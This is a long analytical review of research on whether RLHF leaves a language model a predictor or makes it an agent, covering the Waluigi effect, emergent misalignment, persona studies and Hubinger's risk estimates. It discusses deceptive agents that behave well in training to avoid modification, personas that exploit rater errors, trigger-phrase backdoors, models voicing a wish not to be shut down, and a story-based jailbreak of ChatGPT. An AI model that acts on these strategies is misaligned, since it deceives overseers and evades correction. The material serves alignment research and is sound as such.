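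In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought the exact form of the penalty might not matter much as long as there was one. They relied on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao and colleagues compared explicit KL penalties with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the explicit penalty produced a higher proxy reward (the score from the model that stands in for human judgement) but no higher true reward. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that the standard training algorithm limits each step. They didn't think the theorem formally covers implicit penalties like these, and they recognised that an experiment about amounts of reward gives little evidence about how a model generalises, which is what matters for their proposal.

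Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models that recommends dropping the KL penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Dropping the penalty sets β to 0, and the theorem no longer applies because its formula divides by β. If rewards are pass/fail, the objective then scores the conditioned distribution the same as any other distribution that always passes.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible advantage in mode collapse, since pre-trained models sometimes produce text that no human would write, and a narrower model might predict people more reliably. Whether it does depends on which mode remains. A collapsed model could also assign all its probability to one author when the evidence made that author only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

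### Behaviour on new prompts

The theorem covers only the prompts used in training, so a model that matched π* perfectly on those could still do almost anything on others. It also doesn't cover how the network arrives at its outputs, which affects what the model does on new prompts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to show an unsafe persona on questions from one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. When training could change every layer, the rates inside and outside the training domain often followed a regular relationship. When training could change only three consecutive layers, the persona spread more readily to other domains if those layers came early in the network.

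In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a behaviour spreads beyond the instruction under which a model learned it. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user. Each run used one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message), which produced 120 fine-tuned models. Some behaviours stayed confined to their system prompt, while others, such as those learned under "You are a helpful assistant", spread widely.

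Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts spread less to other prompts, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In another experiment, they trained a model to give its ordinary responses to generic web text under a "playful" prompt, which brought its activations under that prompt closer to their usual state, and then trained new behaviours. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to pass it), the gap between the rate under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

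We can explain this by treating the model as inferring who wrote the text. Odd behaviour under a prompt that describes an odd character is evidence mainly about that character, while the same behaviour under an ordinary prompt is evidence about the assistant. But this explanation needs an assumption about which hidden states different prompts share, and the KL theorem doesn't include one.

### Do models update their beliefs like Bayesians?

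Some researchers have tested Bayesian models of behaviour directly, mostly on prompts. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied prompts together with steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal activations. They proposed that examples in a prompt act as evidence for a persona and that steering shifts the persona's prior. Their formula for the persona's log odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it is absent) is

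log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting odds, m is the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt, while a, γ and α are numbers fitted to the data. The persona becomes more likely than not when the total passes zero. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this takes 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number to 16.

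Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that included psychopathy and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 examples in which an assistant answered yes or no as the persona would, then asked it a new question. For steering strengths not used in the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and observed tipping points correlated at 0.97.

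The formula predicts well, but it is not quite Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, independent examples should each add the same amount to the log odds, but the fitted formula gives later examples less weight. It also describes averages over many questions, and it covers only two alternatives, the persona or its absence. The pattern failed under very strong steering, and in another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

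Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, object that a model's prediction doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. Suppose two observers start with no preference between heads and tails, and one sees one head in two coin tosses while the other sees 20 in 40. Both predict heads with probability 0.5, but one more head moves the first to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models by giving them evidence about a coin, then adding new tosses and measuring how far their estimates moved.

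A Bayesian would treat a list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence stating the number of heads among them as the same evidence, equal to 64 observations. Across the nine models, the list counted for between 20 and 53 new observations, and the sentence for between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. Steering could produce the same answer as a list of tosses, but in the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses undid the effect of steering, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. When the counts were first written down in a reasoning step, the evidence counted for 58 to 67 observations in either form, and the models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

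Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and reassess the weight of that evidence from the text in front of them. They did not test fine-tuning, which differs in that it leaves no text for the model to reread. If fine-tuning resembles steering in this respect, the number of training examples may be a poor guide to how easily a later prompt can overrule what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. It then accepted all of them, and a system prompt telling it to refuse lowered that to 26.2 per cent. The model without this training accepted none with the same prompt. The training and the prompt clearly had opposing effects, as conflicting evidence would, but one such result can't show whether they combined in the proportions that Bayes' rule requires.

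Theorists disagree about whether to describe fine-tuning in Bayesian terms. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models learning from a prompt as Bayesian updating, but fine-tuning as an optimisation that fits new data while keeping the network's weights near their pre-trained values. A penalty on the squared distance from those values can be interpreted as a bell-shaped prior centred on them, but this is a prior over weights and need not correspond to any belief about authors. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly cautions that a trained model can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks even if its training was not a Bayesian update over its weights.

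*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) found that light fine-tuning helped most on tasks where a model's expectations about likely outputs had distorted its answers. It describes part of this effect as "prior removal". In the KL theorem, by contrast, training never removes the starting probabilities, so two texts with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other before training.

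*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) more directly tests the idea that fine-tuning is evidence about an author, which it calls the inference account. On this account, a model trained on competent but harmful examples in one narrow area revises its estimate of who is writing, and since it uses that estimate everywhere, its behaviour changes everywhere. In the experiment, this kind of training produced misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. Removing a small set of persona-related directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced this to zero. Adding those directions to a model without such training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. So the broad change seems to depend on something that was in the model before fine-tuning, as the inference account predicts. But training could also simply strengthen whichever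 existing feature is most useful, without anything that resembles weighing evidence.

Conditioning should change how probable each persona is without changing how well the model can portray it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how models answered questionnaires as various personas before and after harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the portrayals seemed cruder and closer to all-or-nothing. The paper proposes that harmful fine-tuning makes some personas more likely and also damages the model's general ability to represent personas, and conditioning would not cause that damage.

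## Which author does fine-tuning select when several fit the data?

If fine-tuning does condition a predictor, the training data narrow down who might be writing but may still leave several candidates. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training a model to be helpful. The model might end up predicting text under the condition "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or simply "The following text is helpful", which doesn't specify an author. All three can earn a high reward, so the reward doesn't show which condition the model has adopted.

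The three conditions lead to different behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. A very helpful AI would keep helping, while an AI that was pretending would stop once its reason for pretending no longer applied.

The same problem arises with a reward for beautiful pictures. A model might learn to predict a world more beautiful than the one in its training data, or it might learn one rater's taste. It might also predict a sycophantic person who wants the rater's approval. All three would probably produce similar pictures in training. But if someone then asked whether a business plan was any good, the sycophant would praise it, whereas a taste for beautiful landscapes would not affect the answer.

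Hubinger and colleagues extend their warning about predicting AIs to fine-tuning, and advise against explicitly training a model to act as an AI. A model trained to act as a helpful human could still be predicting a person who only pretends to be helpful, but that person would have only human abilities. Developers of chat products mostly do the opposite and train an assistant that presents itself as an AI.

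Commercial pressure should remove some of the unwanted readings. For example, a fine-tuned model might treat a user's question as the start of a longer prompt and continue the question instead of answering it. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this anyway, because such a model is useless. But a model that predicts a pretender may work very well as a product for a long time, so developers have no similar reason to notice the problem.

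### The odds of a pretender

Bayes' rule gives the odds between a sincere AI and a pretending one after n independent examples x₁ to xₙ:

P(sincere | data) / P(pretender | data) = P(sincere) / P(pretender) × ∏ P(xᵢ | sincere) / P(xᵢ | pretender)

Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the sincere AI over the pretender. If both would write every transcript with the same probability, each ratio in the product is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many transcripts there are. A predictor with these odds would portray a pretender in about one conversation in ten. Its users might not notice, because the pretender would behave well in most of them.

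Small differences in how well the two authors fit each example compound over many examples. Suppose raters make mistakes that a pretender would exploit, so that the average example is 1 per cent more likely under the pretender. Over 1,000 examples, this multiplies the pretender's odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Odds that start at 9 to 1 against the pretender are even after 221 examples and about 2,300 to 1 in its favour after 1,000. The mistakes needn't be common, since ten answers in the thousand, each 2.7 times as likely under the pretender, have about the same effect if the other 990 fit both authors equally well.

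The figure of 21,000 assumes that the model treats all the examples as evidence about a single writer and gives each its full weight. Bigelow and colleagues found that models discount later examples in prompts. If fine-tuning also discounted later examples, and did so by a square-root rule, 1,000 examples would count as about 32, and the pretender's odds would rise by a factor of only 1.4.

Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a smaller shift still, because it updates the starting model separately for each prompt. If a pretender is 1 per cent more likely to satisfy the rater on every prompt, the sincere AI remains about 8.9 times as likely as the pretender, however many prompts there are. A weaker penalty makes the rater's verdicts count for more, and a real network shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns on one prompt may affect its answers to others. Raters'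 errors favour the pretender under all these assumptions, but nobody knows by how much.

### Which data could tell them apart

The table compares four kinds of training example, using invented figures and starting from odds of 9 to 1 in each row.

| What each example shows | Probability if sincere | Probability if pretending | Odds of sincere to pretending after five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A correct answer to an ordinary question | 90% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
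| A statement that the AI means well | 80% | 80% | 9 to 1 |
| An admission of a mistake the rater would have missed | 40% | 20% | 288 to 1 |
| A confident falsehood the rater believed | 5% | 15% | 1 to 27 |

The last two rows show why training on approval can go wrong. The AI may get less approval when it admits a mistake, so training may discourage admissions, while a falsehood that the rater believes can get full approval. To get evidence of sincerity, developers need raters who reward admissions and can spot errors that a pretender would expect them to miss.

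Good behaviour when cheating looks easy is also evidence against a pretender, provided that a pretender would have cheated. A pretender that suspected a test would behave well too, so the test would leave the odds unchanged. For a predictor, the effect of a test depends on how the model predicts a pretender would behave. If it predicts one clever enough to suspect every test, no test result can change the odds.

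Reading the model's written reasoning has the same limitation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that trusting it requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner. Someone only pretending to be trustworthy would write reassuring reasoning if they expected people to read it. Reading the reasoning can still help if the model predicts that pretenders would be careless in what they write.

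When no available data can separate the two authors, which one fine-tuning selects depends on their odds beforehand. Those odds come largely from pre-training, and developers can try to change them in ways other than adding more examples of good answers.

### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, made the related, stronger claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property. A "luigi" is the character that developers want, and a "waluigi" is its opposite, which may be pretending to be the luigi. The names come from Nintendo's Luigi and his villainous counterpart.

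Nardo began with prompts that praise a character. Describing her as smart and honest usually improves the answers, but adding that she has an IQ of 9,000 suggests bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make foolish mistakes. Too much praise can therefore select a worse author. In Nardo's main example, a character called Bob agrees that he hates croissants and loves an English breakfast. A good predictor has to allow for the possibility that Bob means it and the possibility that he secretly loves croissants but lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast.

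Nardo gave three reasons for expecting the opposite character to be easy to elicit. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Stories also pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits. Finally, most of a character's description length goes into specifying traits such as politeness, and reversing a trait adds only a little.

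Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 20 bits to pick out the luigi, which corresponds to a prior of about one in a million, and 3 more bits to reverse it. The waluigi then starts at about one in 8 million. If training leaves only these two characters and both fit the data equally well, the waluigi's probability rises to one in nine. So even if the argument works, the waluigi becomes more likely than it was in the base model, but its odds against the luigi stay at 1 to 8. The argument also applies only to waluigis that behave well in training, because the data would rule out an openly hostile one.

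*thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply from September 2023, argued that the effect should not occur for simple properties when both the property and its opposite are already in the training data. This seems right on Nardo's own reasoning, since training would then do little to make the opposite easier to find.

Nardo also conjectured that long conversations end with the waluigi in control. A rude character may be polite for a while, so polite remarks don't rule one out, but a single rude remark rules out a character who is always polite. Nardo cited conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, turned hostile and was never seen to become friendly again.

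Commenters found a mistake in this argument. Suppose the luigi always writes A, while the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds of the luigi and so makes B less likely. The chance that B ever appears is 50 per cent, the prior probability of the waluigi.

Other commenters replied that a model with a limited context window loses old evidence. If the window holds only the last ten outputs, the waluigi's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, and B should appear about once in 2,050 outputs. If the waluigi then writes only B, the model never goes back. But this depends on a very short window; with one of 100 outputs, B would appear about once in 2.5 × 10^30 outputs, effectively never. A waluigi that writes B only 1 per cent of the time is much harder to rule out, and even with the longer window, B would appear about once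 in 370 outputs.

Nardo conceded that the collapse isn't inevitable, and suggested that the waluigis left after training are those that behave well until a particular trigger phrase appears. Good behaviour without the trigger is then no evidence for or against them, so the odds again stay at 9 to 1.

It is also doubtful that bad behaviour is permanent. Commenters noted that stories often contain good characters who pretend to be bad. One commenter used a story about freeing a prisoner to get ChatGPT to explain how to start a car without its key. The model added a warning that this was illegal and later refused another request in the same story. Someone asked whether the refusal might have come from a deceptive waluigi, but if both compliance and refusal fit the theory, neither is evidence for it.

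Nardo made the strongest claim about RLHF, arguing that it can't remove deceptive waluigis, because they give the answers that raters want, and that it probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Nardo cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some worrying traits, such as a stated wish not to be shut down, generally increased with model size and with the amount of RLHF. One commenter objected that surviving training is different from being strengthened by it. A character that behaves perfectly and then rants about toaster ovens would also get good ratings, but nobody expects RLHF to produce it. Training favours the deceptive character only if it gets higher ratings than the sincere one. Raters' errors could cause this, but Nardo doesn't show that they do.

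Another commenter restated the idea in terms of predictive models, and I think this version holds up best. In this version, training for helpfulness leaves only the hypotheses consistent with past helpfulness, so any harm that does occur will probably be strange. One such hypothesis is that the model should predict a deceptive AI.

### A later mathematical version

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, turn the Waluigi effect into a theorem. They represent a model as a combination of personas, each with its own probabilities for the possible outputs. They combine the personas by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling them to add up to 1. They ask what happens if developers give the Luigi persona more weight while a limit keeps the model's overall outputs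 close to what they were before.

Something then has to offset Luigi's extra influence. Suppose Luigi pushes the outputs one unit in a good direction, Waluigi pushes them one unit the other way, and a third persona is neutral. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the total shift can be at most 0.04, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.06. At that minimum, the neutral persona loses 0.16 and the model still moves 0.04 towards Luigi, so more weight on Waluigi doesn't mean worse behaviour overall.

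Waluigi's weight doesn't have to increase if another benevolent persona loses weight instead. Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight. That case seems impossible because the weights must add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no other persona loses any, Waluigi must lose weight, which contradicts the conclusion that it must gain.

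Their other main result on Waluigi is that, for a given small change to their mathematical model, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They call the model a theoretical baseline, and they didn't test this result on a trained network.

A predictor that is unsure which of two people is writing averages their probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be the author. Lee and colleagues' model instead multiplies the probabilities, so its weights measure influence on the output and can't be read as beliefs about who the author is.

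A direct test would measure how easily prompts bring out the opposite of a trait before and after training for that trait. One commenter under Nardo's post proposed comparing a base model with one trained by RLHF. Another pointed out that more capable models are better at following strange prompts of every kind. A fair test would also need to measure how easily prompts bring out unrelated characters. If those became just as accessible, the effect would not be specific to opposites.

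### Portrayed deception and real deception

The pretenders discussed so far are characters in a predictor's text. The predictor isn't trying to make their deception succeed, much as a novelist can write a convincing liar without lying to anyone. With a deceptive agent, the model itself is trying to deceive.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a predictor from a deceptive agent by what each tracks and how it chooses its output. A predictor tracks the source of its data, while a deceptive agent might track the number of paperclips in the world and output whatever it expects to lead to more of them. The agent's outputs can look the same as a predictor's as long as good predictions keep it from being changed or replaced.

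A predictor that is only portraying a deceptive AI can still cause real harm. Hubinger and colleagues say that a pure predictor would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. If a predictor has access to a computer and portrays an AI that steals files, the theft is real regardless of the network's own aims.

Developers can try to fix a predictor that portrays a deceiver by changing its evidence about who is writing. They can condition on human authors, ask for work that people could plausibly produce, or correct the rater errors that made a pretender likely. If the new evidence makes a deceiver improbable, the predictor will usually stop portraying one. A deceptive agent, however, would learn from the same evidence what its developers now want to see, and could supply it without changing its aim.

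Hubinger and colleagues' plan for avoiding a deceptive agent relies on prediction being a simple goal to train into a model. They also suggest keeping the data-collection process simple, so that a predictor has less to learn about its "camera". They hope transparency and interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, can deal with the remaining risk. None of these measures would settle which author a predictor portrays, because even if we could prove that a model only predicts, we would not know whether it was predicting a sincere AI or one pretending to be sincere.

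It's hard to distinguish the two kinds of deception by reading transcripts. Developers could change the context so that a deceptive author becomes very unlikely and see whether the bad behaviour stops. If it continued, that would be evidence that the model wasn't just portraying a deceptive author, though it might also have failed to notice the change. If it stopped, the model could be a predictor, but it could also be an agent that had realised what the developers were looking for.

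A fine-tuned model that writes about hiding its goals from its trainers could be a deceptive agent or a predictor portraying one. A deceptive agent has to understand that it is a model in training, since otherwise it would have no reason to behave well to further its aim. But Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor can portray someone who understands their situation without having that understanding itself. They expect pre-training to give a model little incentive at first to work out its own situation, but warn that reinforcement learning may change this.

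## Does a fine-tuned model remain a predictor, or does it become an agent?

The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is the claim that RLHF leaves a model a predictor, conditioned in some particular way, rather than turning it into an agent that pursues reward or another goal. Hubinger and colleagues called it "plausible, but uncertain" and listed whether it is true among the main questions they wanted answered.

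The proposal depends on the answer because its safety measures mostly work by changing the evidence about what the model is predicting. If the hypothesis holds and the model is still a predictor, developers can choose rewards that produce a safe condition, but new evidence wouldn't change the goal of a model that had become an agent. The KL theorem doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true, because it describes the best distribution of outputs, not how a network produces them.

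### What pre-training rewards

Hubinger and colleagues expected a base model to be a predictor mainly because prediction is a simple goal to specify once a model understands the world. They also pointed out that pre-training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about the long term. A deceptive agent has to care about the long term, or it would have no reason to behave well now to get something later. It also has to know that it is in training, and they thought this knowledge would help only slightly with predicting text.

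Jacob Pfau questioned that last point in a comment. He expected self-knowledge to become more useful as developers clean their datasets more strictly, presumably because a model that understands the cleaning can better predict which data will remain. Hubinger replied that he meant only that self-knowledge matters less in pre-training than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world. The proposal does predict that models will eventually acquire self-knowledge during pre-training, so the longer safe period it offers is still temporary.

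A good predictor contains much of what an agent needs. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts their writing well must be able to represent long-term planning. A base model may use this ability only to predict people who plan, but later training could lead the model to use it for other purposes.

### Two routes to an agent

Suppose developers use RLHF to make a model helpful. At first the model predicts what a very helpful agent would write, which involves representing what that character knows and how it would express itself. But the reward depends only on the outputs, and much of this modelling may not improve them. Training could gradually remove everything except the part that chooses actions to achieve an aim, and let that part determine the output directly, which would make the network itself an agent. Hubinger and colleagues think this could happen because the model no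 longer has to predict every kind of text, as it did in pre-training, but only what one character would write.

The other route depends on how much information the network has to store. A prompt states the condition in words, but RLHF has to build it into the network's weights. A condition that describes exactly the right sort of helpful agent may be very complicated. A deceptive agent with a simple goal doesn't need to store that condition, because it can work out during training what its developers want to see.

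This could reverse the advantage that predictors have in pre-training, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, given a good model of the world, it takes 30 bits to specify the goal of prediction and 60 bits to specify some simple long-term goal. If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a solution, training is about a billion times as likely to find the predictor as the deceptive agent. Now suppose a condition is added that takes 200 bits to describe.

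| How the model gets its condition | Bits for the predictor | Bits for the deceptive agent | Which one training favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No condition | 30 | 60 | Predictor, by 2^30 |
| A prompt supplies it | 30 | 60 | Predictor, by 2^30 |
| The weights store all 200 bits | 230 | 60 | Agent, by 2^170 |
| The weights store a 20-bit pointer | 50 | 60 | Predictor, by 2^10 |

The last row covers the case where the base model already represents a suitable character, so RLHF only has to point to it. By this reasoning, it should be safer to train a model to portray a familiar kind of person than an intricate character its developers made up. But nobody knows how to measure these description lengths in a real network, or how strongly training favours shorter ones.

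### Path dependence and safeguards

Which route is more dangerous depends on how path-dependent training is, meaning how much the final model depends on its starting point and on the order in which it learned things. If path dependence is high, training adapts what is already in the network, so the danger is that it keeps only the optimising part of an agent the model was predicting. If path dependence is low, training tends to reach the simplest kind of solution that earns a high reward, whatever the starting point.

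Hubinger and colleagues think the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is much more likely to hold if path dependence is high. The main argument for the hypothesis is that RLHF starts from a model that is probably a predictor, and this starting point matters little if path dependence is low.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests two safeguards for the high path-dependence case. Developers could mix ordinary pre-training into RLHF, or use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Either should keep the model able to predict text in general, which makes it harder for training to discard the predictive machinery. Neither makes a complicated condition any shorter, so they should help less when path dependence is low. An agent could also satisfy both safeguards without being a predictor, by keeping its predictive ability as a tool, just as a deceptive agent would predict well during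 pre-training.

If the hypothesis is false, developers might still get the same conditions through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step, or through a soft prompt, a set of numbers that developers tune and feed to the network in place of words. A soft prompt could express conditions that are hard to put into words, and it would do so without changing the network's weights to store them.

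Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent deceptive agents than contain them. Spot checks are a poor defence because an agent can give a deceptive answer on the chance that nobody will check it, and one such answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Predictions of what people would write in an imaginary world also have no true answer to be checked against. Hubinger and colleagues hope that interpretability tools can instead detect the preconditions for deception, such as long-term goals, before a model becomes deceptive.

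A model whose only goal is prediction could still end up running an agent. To solve a hard problem efficiently, it might search through possible algorithms and run one that has harmful aims. An aligned agent would try to avoid this because the result would be bad, but a predictor has no preference about it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest relying more on written reasoning, so that the model can do difficult work before any single pass through the network can carry out such a search.

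### Is conditioning safer than fine-tuning?

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, doubted that the distinction matters much for safety. In an online discussion in early 2023, he argued that RLHF is probably no less safe than imitating people or conditioning a predictor when the resulting models are equally useful. He was uncertain, and expected that only experiments could settle the question.

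A commenter defended the claim, arguing that a base model is fairly safe because its predictions reflect the real world. In the commenter's view, a model trained to be polite has to predict a world like ours but with politer conversations, and this might affect its other predictions in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano replied that almost all the differences people were worried about come from supervised fine-tuning. He couldn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text, and said the argument felt like "magical thinking". He thought some ways of conditioning a base model were far more dangerous than fine-tuning on demonstrations, such as telling it that a future artificial general intelligence is writing the text.

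Christiano did accept one form of the worry, that a model trained on approval will probably try to produce whatever its raters approve of, even if that means manipulating them.

In the same discussion, Sam Marks made a related point about a common alternative to RLHF. Developers can label a model's outputs by quality, retrain the model on the labelled texts and then ask for outputs labelled "GOOD". Marks expected the best outputs to come from cases where the model happened to imitate a useful, goal-directed character. Conditioning on the label would then select for that kind of character just as much as reinforcement learning does.

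Another commenter replied to Christiano that portraying a harmful agent is different from being one. If a predictor had a goal that distorted its predictions, predictive training would penalise the distortion. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide this correction, so a harmful goal could become part of the network. Christiano asked what difference this makes, since both models output actions that they predict will have certain effects.

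The commenter replied with a thought experiment. Developers use reinforcement learning to train one model to score well on a truthfulness probe, a tool that reads a network's internal activations. They then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs exactly. The two models behave identically, but the commenter expected the first to score higher on the probe, because its training had shaped its internal workings for that. The second should therefore be easier to inspect.

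This answers Christiano's question in principle, because two models with the same outputs can differ in how far their developers can trust what they find by inspecting the internals. It doesn't show that RLHF usually makes a model's internals misleading, which is the experimental question he raised. The commenter also agreed with him about predicting human demonstrators, so their remaining dispute is about training on rewards. Christiano's point holds either way for users who act directly on a model's output, because a model that is only portraying a deceiver can still do harm.

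### Can a prompt draw out what reinforcement learning produces?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests an experiment to test the hypothesis. For anything an RLHF model can do, researchers could look for a prompt, a soft prompt or a chain of prompts that gets the base model to do the same. If they always found one, RLHF might only be conditioning the model, and developers might not need it.

Nobody can try every prompt, so a more practical test is to give a base model the same problem many times and see whether it ever produces what the trained model produces reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They tested the models on mathematics, programming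 and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts was correct.

The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a 2024 American mathematics competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

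A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts, while the trained version solves one on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate is 45 per cent for the trained version and 2 per cent for the base model. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained version still solves only one.

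Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. They found that distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, could extend the range of problems a model could solve. Their results are roughly what we would expect if reinforcement learning conditions the base model on giving a correct answer. The exception is the problems that the model could no longer solve after training. Exact conditioning would never remove a correct solution, but mode collapse could explain the loss.

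Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on about 136,000 problems that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model often did better than the starting model even when both had many attempts, and it succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. There was little or no improvement with many attempts on some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well.

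Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of tasks and the length of training. *ProRL* also started with a model distilled from a larger reasoning model, so its starting point was not a base model in the 2023 proposal's sense.

*ProRL* combines a KL penalty with occasional resets, at which the current model becomes the new reference point. If each stage of training reached the theoretical optimum, the first would turn the starting probabilities π0 into a distribution proportional to π0 × exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. The second stage would start from there and give a distribution proportional to π0 × exp(2r/β), the same as a single stage with half the penalty. After n stages with the same reward, the effective penalty weight is β/n. The penalty therefore limits how far each stage moves the model, but not the total distance from the original.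 The ideal result still fits the conditioning hypothesis, because it is the original model conditioned on the same evidence counted n times.

The conditioning hypothesis is therefore hard to refute by sampling. If a starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 97 per cent chance of never solving it in 256, yet a strong enough condition could make that rare solution common. This also makes the hypothesis less reassuring, because Hubinger and colleagues warn against conditioning on something the model considers very improbable.

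Both studies examine success on problems with checkable answers. RLHF also shapes a model's character, and a base model's ability to find a proof is weak evidence about whether the trained model has acquired a goal.

### Why matching behaviour can't settle it

If researchers found a prompt that made a base model reproduce everything an RLHF model writes, this would show that the base model can portray the same character, but the RLHF model might still produce its outputs in another way. For example, a deceptive agent that behaves as its trainers want could match a well-prompted predictor on every test. Failing to find such a prompt wouldn't prove that the RLHF model is an agent either, because the researchers may have missed the right prompt, or training may have taught a predictor something new.

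An appendix to the 2023 proposal lists possible markers of agentic behaviour, such as whether a model resists being shut down, wants money, or will be unhelpful now to be more helpful later. If these markers were much stronger after RLHF, that might count against the hypothesis, but a predictor asked to portray an agent would show them too. The appendix therefore suggests comparing the model with people. A model that behaves much more like an agent than humans do is probably not just predicting a human, though it could be predicting something else that is highly agentic. A deceptive agent could also give answers that hide its aims.

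One commenter considered a remark like "I want money" to be very weak evidence that a model is an agent. The commenter argued that a network that was secretly an agent would depart from good prediction in ways that consistently served some goal. Hubinger agreed that the markers mostly don't test whether a model is a predictor, but thought they were still useful for measuring how agentic the predicted character is.

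The commenter's test suits base models better than fine-tuned ones. Researchers can compare a base model's predictions with real text, but after RLHF no body of real text shows what the model should have predicted. They could instead compare the fine-tuned model with the ideal distribution from the KL theorem, where they can estimate that distribution. Mode collapse would complicate this comparison, because trained models already depart from the ideal for reasons that need not involve a goal.

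The proposal's other suggestion is to test how easily further training restores a model's original predictions. If a little training is enough, most of the original distribution is probably still there. That would be evidence that RLHF had not removed the predictor, but an agent that had kept its predictive ability could also pass this test.

### Hubinger's later estimates

In November 2025, Hubinger reassessed these risks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. It revisits estimates from a talk he gave in early 2024.

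| Way in which training could produce misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-training alone, with enough scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long-term tasks | 20–25% | No new figure; still his greatest concern |

He lowered the first estimate because pre-trained models had become much larger and had still not turned into agents. He took this as support for the 2023 argument that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor "even in the limit". This is some evidence, but it is limited because a capable deceptive agent would also look like a predictor. The evidence is stronger if the first deceptive agents would be clumsy enough for researchers to notice.

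Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier disputed with Hubinger how much the 2023 paper claimed, in the comments on *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue from the end of 2023 published about a year later. Hubinger wrote that since mid-2022 he had thought pre-training, alone or with light further training, was unlikely to produce a coherent deceptive agent. He put the chance at about 1 per cent and said the paper made his position very clear.

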